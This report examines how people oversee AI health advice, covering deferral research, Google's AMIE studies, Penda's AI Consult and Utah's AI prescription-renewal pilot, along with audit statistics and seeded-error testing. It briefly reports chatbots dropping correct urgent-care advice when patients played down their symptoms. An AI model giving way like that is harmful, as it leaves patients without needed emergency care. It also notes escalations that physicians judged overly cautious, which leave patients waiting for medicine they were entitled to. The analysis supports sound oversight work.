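A service could refer a case to an expert when two independent judgements disagree. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* simulates a system in which an AI and a human examiner each assess a scan, and an expert decides only if they disagree. Disagreement can reveal an error that the AI made with full confidence, but not one that both readers made, so the second reader should be someone unlikely to share the AI's mistakes, such as a nurse who can question the patient.

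### AI that learns when to defer

A low-confidence flag reflects only how likely the AI is to be wrong, but sending a case to a person helps only if that person is likely to do better. Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to train AI systems to account for both. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 formalised the problem of training a model together with the rule for when to defer.

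*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed early on that dividing work between doctors and an AI could reduce errors. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, compared with 4% for an AI that read every image. The best division of images between the two reduced the rate to 3.5%. The AI made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so more doctors could look at the difficult ones.

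Most later medical research simulated the human readers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A standard learning-to-defer system, which chose between the two, did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who also saw the AI's prediction, raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the system sent 38% of cases to radiologists.

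The best version did just as well when given only the condition in question, such as a fracture, without the image. It had apparently learned which reader to rely on for each condition. If that holds for health advice, a service might get much of the benefit from a simple table of topics built from its own error records. But Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite expert, which is not someone a patient could consult.

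Other studies found less value in showing people the AI's answer. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an experiment in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored how much it overlapped with what they already knew. The economists who ran it concluded that it was usually best to give a case to either the AI or a person, not both. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI looked confident. The best policy in that study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing.

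Calculations based on past readings assume that people work the same way once the AI starts deferring to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They had 259 hospital clinicians choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure that had up to three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians missed 31% of the treatments patients needed. They missed 42% on the same kind of decision when the AI withheld its prediction and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians who saw the AI's wrong predictions missed 41% and also gave more needless treatment.

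When the AI didn't mention the condition, the clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood an omission didn't mean this. A service that measures its nurses' catch rate without AI could therefore overestimate how many flagged errors they will stop. If the 80% catch rate in the earlier example fell by the same 11 points, the review would stop 97 errors instead of 112, which is still more than a quick look at everything would stop. The increase was much smaller among clinicians who had used decision software before, so training might help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups.

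Which cases reach the reviewer also depends on the model. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same 200 descriptions of simulated patients. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 cases. Even when given all the facts, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini made a diagnosis in 92%. A service that replaces its model could abruptly change its nurses' workload, and would have to measure the flag again.

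### Harms that are hard to add

The formula puts a child's death and a wasted evening in a hospital waiting room on the same scale. Doctors who use risk scores have to make similar comparisons. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns 95 points of harm to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, and 5 to a needless intervention. Detection therefore reduces the harm by 80 points. Using 80 for H and 5 for h gives a break-even rate of 0.7%, close to the earlier result. But these weights are value judgements, and the family that makes the needless trip is usually not the one that the review protects.

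A service can calculate the weight at which its decision would change instead of choosing a weight, as Lijo recommends for time and errors. With the AI that is seriously wrong 0.2% of the time, the nurse stops seven serious errors in every 10,000 answers, raises about 200 false alarms and makes everyone wait. If a false alarm still counts as 5 and the wait as 0.1, reviewing everything is worthwhile only if stopping one serious error is worth at least 57 false alarms. Many people would accept that trade-off for advice about swallowed tablets but not for advice about a mild rash, so the service should do the calculation separately for each kind of advice.

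## Choosing the position: before, during or after the advice is given

When a reviewer can check the advice depends heavily on how long the patient can safely wait. A patient renewing blood pressure tablets can wait a day for a doctor's signature, but someone with crushing chest pain can't. The choice also depends on whether anyone else will see the patient if the reviewer doesn't.

### Review before release

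Google has built an AI that gives the patient no advice until a doctor approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text. A second program screens each message and removes advice specific to the patient, such as a diagnosis or a recommended test. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. The doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

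Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of doctors rated the results. An AI model scored the diagnoses.

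| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed danger signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the list of diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |

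The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage, because they had no training for this unusual task and normally give advice during the consultation. The last row matters most for a checkpoint. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The panel also judged that reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 43% of cases.

The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had got wrong, and they often added an urgent test or a higher level of care. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from a note, which could hide some of the benefit of review. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the study doesn't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

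Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. Both studies were simulations, so a real clinic might save more or less time. The reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. They also wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software did not allow. That is a serious limitation when the interview has left out a third of the listed danger signs, although even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them.

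Having a doctor review the advice before the patient receives it suits advice that can wait a few hours and that depends on a long medical history, such as whether to start a new medicine. It is a bad fit for emergencies, because the patient hears nothing useful until the doctor opens the case.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has since tried a different version of AMIE in a Boston clinic, one that told patients about possible diagnoses itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the conversation risked clinical harm.

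The supervising doctors stopped none of the 100 chats. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The patients were also low-risk, because the clinic's triage staff had already excluded emergencies and the researchers had excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two people still passed this screening and then wanted help with pregnancy or mental health, because the reason for the visit in their records was not what they wanted to discuss. A service that routes patients by their stated complaint should expect similar mismatches.

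The study had no comparison group and used a second doctor to supervise live for every patient, so it can't show that AMIE saves doctors' time. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

Some companies have tried a middle course between approving advice beforehand and monitoring it constantly. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. Alan excludes high-risk conversations. The reviewer can correct a mistake while the patient is still likely to be paying attention, but the service needs a doctor on duty whenever it is open.

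### Escalation by rule or by the AI's own doubt

A service that can't review every conversation has to decide which ones to pass to a person. It can pass along any that mention a danger sign on a fixed list, such as chest pain or weakness on one side of the body, or it can have the AI refer cases where the AI's confidence is low.

Fixed rules are easy to inspect and test, but they tend to refer too many people. Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*, studied 62,006 users of a Brazilian hospital's app. The app has 17 sets of fixed questions, one for each common complaint, and each set ends by recommending either an emergency department or a video consultation. Users went through these sets 194,976 times, and 59% of the time the app recommended the emergency department. The rules also missed people, as doctors referred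 14% of the cases sent to video to an emergency department.

About 63% of users tried more than one set of questions, and 28% tried four or more. People whom the app had sent to an emergency department were more likely to try again than those it had offered a video call. Some who tried again had probably picked the wrong complaint the first time, but others may have been looking for a different answer, as some webPOISONCONTROL users apparently were. If someone reports a danger sign under "headache" and then starts again under "muscle pain", the software should carry the danger sign over.

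Users can also persuade a chatbot to withdraw correct advice to seek urgent care. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots on simulated patients who played down their symptoms. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child, but they often withdrew their advice when the patient wrote that it was "literally just a tiny amount" or worried about a wasted trip. The version for Kenya initially kept to its advice in only two of nine scenarios. After the developers revised it, it did so in every scenario in which the patient played down symptoms.

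Instructions to the model were not enough to fix this, because some of the failures came from the software that routed messages around it. A safer design would use a separate program to watch for danger signs and would let only a person cancel an escalation. The program should check every message, since the decisive fact may come late. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), the user needs only brief self-care advice if a later message reports a skipped meal and a quick recovery, but needs emergency care if it reports one-sided weakness. A model may not give such a message enough weight, a problem stated in the title of *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026).

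No list covers every danger, so there is a case for also involving a human when the AI is uncertain. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This also improves the chatbot's store of answers over time. But models seldom express uncertainty. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a model did not commit to an answer in four of 60 triage cases, while a clinician who read 16 of the same cases with the model's replies did not commit in six. The 16 may have been harder than average, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

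A vague answer is also a poor substitute for handing the patient over to a person. In one of those 16 cases, the clinician read the model's hedged reply as a refusal to decide, and thought the patient needed a firm recommendation to get urgent care. The patient would not have had that recommendation or a person to ask.

Estimates of the benefit of uncertainty-based escalation are often too high. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends sending messages to a human reviewer when models are uncertain or disagree, but its estimate of the benefit assumes that the reviewer is always right. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is an upper limit, since the escalated messages are the ambiguous ones. A sensible service would use fixed rules to escalate the dangers it must not miss and model uncertainty to add cases, but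 would never let model confidence override a rule.

### Whether people follow the handover

If escalation only means displaying "go to hospital", the user still decides whether to go. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* found that 69% of adults told by the English telephone service to go to an emergency department arrived at one within two days, nearly all of them within four hours. Some of the others may have got better or gone to a smaller unit that the data did not cover.

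People seem less willing to follow advice from a website than from a telephone service. According to *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*, 67.5% of people who used the online version of NHS 111 followed its advice, compared with 88% of those who used telephone triage. Other digital tools had similar or lower rates, but the lowest, 57%, comes from a Dutch survey with only 35 replies. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, which describes this survey, also covers an NHS pilot in which people told to ring 999 or go to an emergency department tended to prefer a GP or self-care.

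Digital advice may also have little effect on people who have already made a plan. In *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, people in a British GP's waiting room tried the symptom checker Ada. Of the 494 who answered, 86% said it had not changed what they would do next, and only six had switched from seeing the GP to going to an emergency department. They were about to see a doctor, so they had little reason to change their plans.

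Suppose 100 people with emergencies use an AI service and its rules catch 70 of them. If 69% of those 70 go to hospital, 48 get there. Improving the rules to catch 80 would raise that to 55. Keeping the old rules but raising compliance to 88%, the rate for telephone triage, would raise it to about 62. The 88% rate covers all kinds of advice and may be too optimistic for emergencies, but the comparison suggests that a service should work on the handover as well as the rules.

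The service could connect the user directly to a nurse and send her the conversation. In an obvious emergency, it should tell the user to ring an ambulance before connecting them to the nurse, who can then help them follow that advice.

### When the AI checks the clinician

A clinic can also reverse the order and have the AI review the clinician's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool, built on GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow is a comment that the officer can ignore. The officer must open and acknowledge a red alert, but can then continue without changing anything.

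Michigan Public (2026) describes how the tool prompted one officer, Njeri, to check the heart of an infant who seemed to have a cold. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. After the AI's suggestion, someone still had to examine the infant to find the defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

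OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was needed. The doctors also judged written notes, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error.

The timing of the alerts mattered because officers found it awkward to take back a plan they had already explained. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan. Penda therefore moved the check to when the officer finishes a section of the notes. At first, 35–40% of visits still ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as among officers who could not see the alerts. The share among officers who could see them fell to 20% only after Penda fixed delays in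 the software, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues.

The doctors still found a treatment error in 34% of visits whose treatment plan ended on a green signal, compared with 68% of those that ended on red. An officer who treated green as approval would therefore miss many errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025 and measured their outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large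 one is unlikely.

The trial also helps explain why better alerts may not lead to better outcomes. AI Consult can warn officers but, unlike a pharmacist, it can't withhold treatment. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed only 20% fully and 57% partly. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

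The officers with AI did write better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to exclude rare harms. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, which cost about four US cents per patient. At that price, a clinic doesn't need a large benefit to justify the check. But this position suits only patients who are already with a clinician, not people using a chatbot alone at home.

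### When a later gatekeeper can help

As in the toddler's case, a later gatekeeper can check advice only if following it brings the patient to them. A pharmacist can stop a bad prescription renewal, but nobody checks a painkiller bought off a supermarket shelf, and a patient told to stay at home sees a gatekeeper only if they ignore the advice or get worse.

Some patients ignore self-care advice. In the NHS 111 data, 18% of adults whose calls ended in self-care went to an emergency department within two days, though this figure includes people who hung up before getting advice. These patients in effect got a second opinion. A service can't rely on patients to seek one themselves, because those most reassured by a wrong answer are the least likely to do so.

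Seeing a doctor doesn't guarantee that the doctor will check the AI's advice either. In the Boston study, staff sent the doctor the AMIE transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor reported not having had a chance to read them. Brodeur and colleagues blame delays in sending the transcripts, which weren't part of the clinic's records system. These doctors still examined their patients, but they couldn't correct a misleading explanation from AMIE without knowing about it.

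A service could release "go to hospital" advice immediately and hold "stay at home" advice for review, since only the first leads to another professional. An unnecessary trip is a burden, but hospital staff can correct the mistake. The drawback is the workload, because a service that tells most users to stay at home, as webPOISONCONTROL did with its first users, would have to hold most of its answers. To reduce that workload, it could release "stay at home" advice automatically where a tested rule shows that the risk is very low, and send the remaining cases to a nurse. A follow-up message or call a few hours after each automatic release would partly replace the missing professional check.

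### Six requests

The table applies these considerations to six common requests. An E marks an entry supported by a study or documented case, and a J marks one that rests on general medical knowledge or judgement.

| Request | Can a wrong answer be undone? | Time available | What a human could learn that the AI can't | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Often not (J) | Minutes (J) | Whether the caller is struggling for breath (E) | Fixed rule that gives emergency advice at once, then a live handover (J) |
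| A child's ingestion | Depends on the substance and dose (E) | Minutes to hours (J) | How the child looks and sounds, and whether that changes by a second call (J) | Fixed rules with a direct connection to a poison centre (E) |
| A drug interaction | Usually, before the first dose; sometimes not afterwards (J) | Until the next dose (J) | Other medicines in the pharmacy's records (E) | Pharmacist before release if the patient already has both drugs; otherwise at the counter (J) |
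| A routine renewal | Usually, by stopping or changing the medicine (J) | Days, if the patient asks early (J) | How the patient takes the medicine in practice (J) | Escalation by rule, then the pharmacist, with sampling audits (J) |
| A new prescription | Partly; a first dose can cause a severe reaction (J) | Usually hours or days (J) | Findings from an examination, such as a heart murmur (E) | Review before release, then the pharmacist (J) |
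| General information | Usually, unless the person acts on it (E) | Usually no deadline (J) | Why the person is asking (J) | No routine review; escalation if the question becomes personal, with sampling audits (J) |

Of the six recommended positions, only fixed rules for swallowed substances have direct evidence, which comes from the comparison of poison centre tools on 800 cases. Nobody has compared the positions with one another on the same requests. The g-AMIE study comes closest for new prescriptions, and it found that review was feasible but didn't reliably improve the diagnosis.

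Where to check for drug interactions depends on whether the patient already has the medicines. If the patient still has to collect one of them, a pharmacist can check at the counter, although the Chicago Tribune's test showed that this check often fails. If the patient has both at home, the chatbot may be the last source of advice before the patient takes them. The service should then consult its own pharmacist and, if a delay is safe, tell the patient not to take the new medicine until the pharmacist replies.

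General information is the hardest to classify, because people often ask for personal advice in general terms. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) tested four chatbots on 222 questions from primary care. Doctors rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama. These are old models, and the questions were requests for advice, so the rate for plain facts from a current model is probably lower. Reviewing every answer would be impractical because hundreds of millions of people ask health questions each week.

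A service can notice when the purpose of a conversation changes. As the bromide case suggests, "What can replace chloride?" is a chemistry question until the user mentions their diet. If the chatbot asks what the substitute is for, the service can use the answer to decide whether the conversation needs a human expert.

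## Reducing review and testing that it still works

If an AI handles routine prescription renewals well, a doctor who signs every one spends most of her time approving correct decisions. The service will eventually want to audit a sample instead. To do that safely, it needs evidence that the AI seldom makes serious errors, and a way to notice if that changes. Utah's Doctronic pilot is an attempt to reduce review in stages.

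### The plan for the Utah pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
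| Two | The next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

News reports describe the thresholds differently. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) put the first at 250 renewal decisions for each class of drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would have to review at least 2,250 decisions before phase two. If the threshold were instead 250 patients in total, with one medicine each, doctors would review an average of about 28 decisions per class.

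According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be about 100 of the 1,000 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) matches the agreement better, since it requires a clinician's review soon after the AI issues a prescription and mentions random sampling only for phase three. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so Fierce Healthcare may have described a later version.

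The AI can renew about 190 medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug. According to a policy memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems incomplete, because the office also proposes requiring recent test results for four drugs on the list: three that prevent blood clots and one for high blood pressure.

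Before deciding, the AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine and a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It must escalate a case that falls outside guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription for a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

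Pharmacists see a label on each renewal from the AI and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor. In phases two and three, the label will include a warning that a doctor may not have read the prescription yet. But the label contains no new information about the patient, and pharmacists may come to ignore it, as they do many software alerts.

Under the agreement, Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't have to reach a pass mark to move to the next phase. Legion, the other prescription service, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A pass mark makes it harder to reduce review too early, but it also gives a company's own doctors a reason not to object.

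### The first five months

Utah published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of all the recommended renewals.

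At these rates, 1,000 requests lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first physician approves about 655 and questions 65. The second approves about 43 of those 65, so neither approves the other 22. For the 280 escalated requests, physicians consider the escalation correct in about 193 cases (69%) and overly cautious in the other 87. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

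The 97% figure makes the AI look better than a full second review might. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, only 596 of the 720, or 83%, would have had both physicians' approval. Nobody has published a second review of those 655 cases, which would include any errors that both the AI and the first physician missed.

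The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The office acknowledges in its memo that pharmacy records may not show a recent pregnancy, new kidney disease or the latest blood tests. A physician who reads the same incomplete record will probably agree with the AI. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or take a free telehealth appointment, but decided not to require either. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and argued that other renewals often rely on equally limited records. That is a reasonable defence of access, but the office also concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

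The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to reach phase three, but they did question 9% of the AI's recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests the AI decides much as a typical reviewer would, but both could be making the same mistakes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, March 2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and lists Mello among its advisers.

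About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside red team, testers who try to make a system fail, found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from supplying controlled drugs. But typical users may also hide a side effect if they are afraid of running out of tablets, so the red team's findings could matter for people who aren't trying to attack the system.

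The office also proposed tighter rules in its May memo. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and have the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of the three anti-clotting drugs. Any "yes" answer would go to a physician. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that several medicines were no longer on the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

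### The call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this reassessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

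The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It said several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, and it invited the board to study the data. This answers the concern about phase one, but the board's main objection is to phase three, when physicians will no longer review most renewals. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

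Other critics were more specific about the evidence they wanted. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that fast-moving clinics could turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and asked for records of when clinicians override the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026) pointed out that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It wanted independent evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and opposed any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

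*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. So ten months after the launch, either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state had kept full review beyond the minimum. The original 12-month agreement would have expired in October, so the state has presumably granted the one extension it allows.

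Utah is trying the same approach on harder tasks. In October it added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). A first prescription needs stronger evidence than a renewal, because no clinician has yet judged the medicine suitable for that patient.

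### What clean cases prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 250 clean cases the bound is 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. An AI with a 1.2% serious error rate would make 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. A service needs about 30,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

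The bound applies only to the mix of cases that doctors reviewed. If an average drug class has 28 patients, finding no errors in that class is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%. Early users may also be younger or healthier than later ones.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she catches a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n·d). At the 55% catch rate of the junior pharmacists in Shanghai, 250 clean cases give a bound of 2.2% and 1,000 give about 0.55%. So a service can't interpret a clean record without measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch.

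Finally, the AI has to stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since some escalations were too cautious. The company also hopes to add more drugs. Both changes may be sensible, but the previous version's clean record doesn't show that a version that approves more requests is safe.

The same arithmetic shows how slowly a small audit can detect a new problem. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check a random 5%. A software update then raises the serious error rate to 1%. The 50 cases checked in the first month have about a 40% chance of including at least one serious error. For a 95% chance, the doctors need about 300 cases, which takes six months, and by then the AI will have issued about 60 seriously wrong renewals. Checking 10% would halve the delay. The service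 could also check more renewals of high-risk drugs, as long as it keeps checking a random sample of the others.

### Seeding errors

A prescription renewal service could seed an error by inventing a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban and, in an answer about diet, mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The AI's draft recommends renewal. If the reviewer approves it, the software records a miss and stops the prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.

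The seeded errors should resemble the AI's real ones, which a supervisor can find in past audits and complaints. Some should be omissions, such as failing to ask about new medicines during an interview. The supervisor should also add unusual cases in which the AI is right, to count false alarms.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, her true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 40 of 50, the range is 67% to 89%. A service will usually need to combine several months of results before it compares individual reviewers.

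Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended combining many results for each screener and using a large, representative collection of threat images. They also advised allowing for how hard each image is, since a gun seen from the side is much easier to recognise than one seen end-on.

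Airports also show the limits of the method. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although US screeners already worked with inserted images. Staff patted down one investigator and missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Inserting images of bags could not have tested that pat-down. Similarly, a nurse may catch every seeded error in a written summary while the service fails to connect patients to her. Some tests should therefore follow an invented patient through the whole service, as the Chicago Tribune's reporters did in pharmacies.

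Seeded errors can mislead in other ways. Reviewers may recognise invented patients by their tidy histories or missing records. Seeding also makes errors more common, which tends to make people catch a larger share of them. If 1% of real cases contain an error and the service seeds another 2%, reviewers will see about three times as many errors as they would otherwise. This may help while the seeding continues, but a week-long test will overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year.

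### Checking real cases

Seeded errors cover only the mistakes the supervisor thought of. To find others, a second clinician should review a random sample of real cases, including ones the first reviewer approved, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. A third clinician can settle disagreements.

Comparing two independent reviews also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of cases, and the second finds eight of those plus two others. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the errors that the first one did. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, there were 15 in total, because 10 is two-thirds of 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so they probably missed one. This estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a question the AI should have asked but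 didn't.

Review time is easier to measure. Managers should use it only to flag suspiciously fast decisions, like those of Cigna's doctors, for a closer look. If they set a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the screen open while they do something else.

A service should also record what reviewers change and how serious each problem was, because a reviewer can correct fifty spellings and still miss a dangerous dose. Someone outside the company should rate the severity without knowing whether the AI or a person made the mistake. If serious corrections then fall, the AI has probably improved if reviewers still catch as many of the errors planted to test them, but if they catch fewer, they may have stopped looking.

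None of these checks shows what happened to the patients. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but the agreement sets no schedule for contacting patients to look for it. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), however, lists safety and adherence among the outcomes the pilot tracks. A better plan would be to contact a random sample of patients after a month and, with their consent, check hospital and pharmacy records. This follow-up should include people whose requests the AI escalated, because some may have gone without their medicine while they waited.

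Follow-up can miss harm. Patients who reply may be healthier than those who don't, as with the third of webPOISONCONTROL users who reported back, and some harm takes longer than a month to appear. A patient may also bleed while taking a blood thinner that any careful doctor would have renewed, so a clinician has to judge whether the decision was wrong given the facts available at the time.

### When to restore full review

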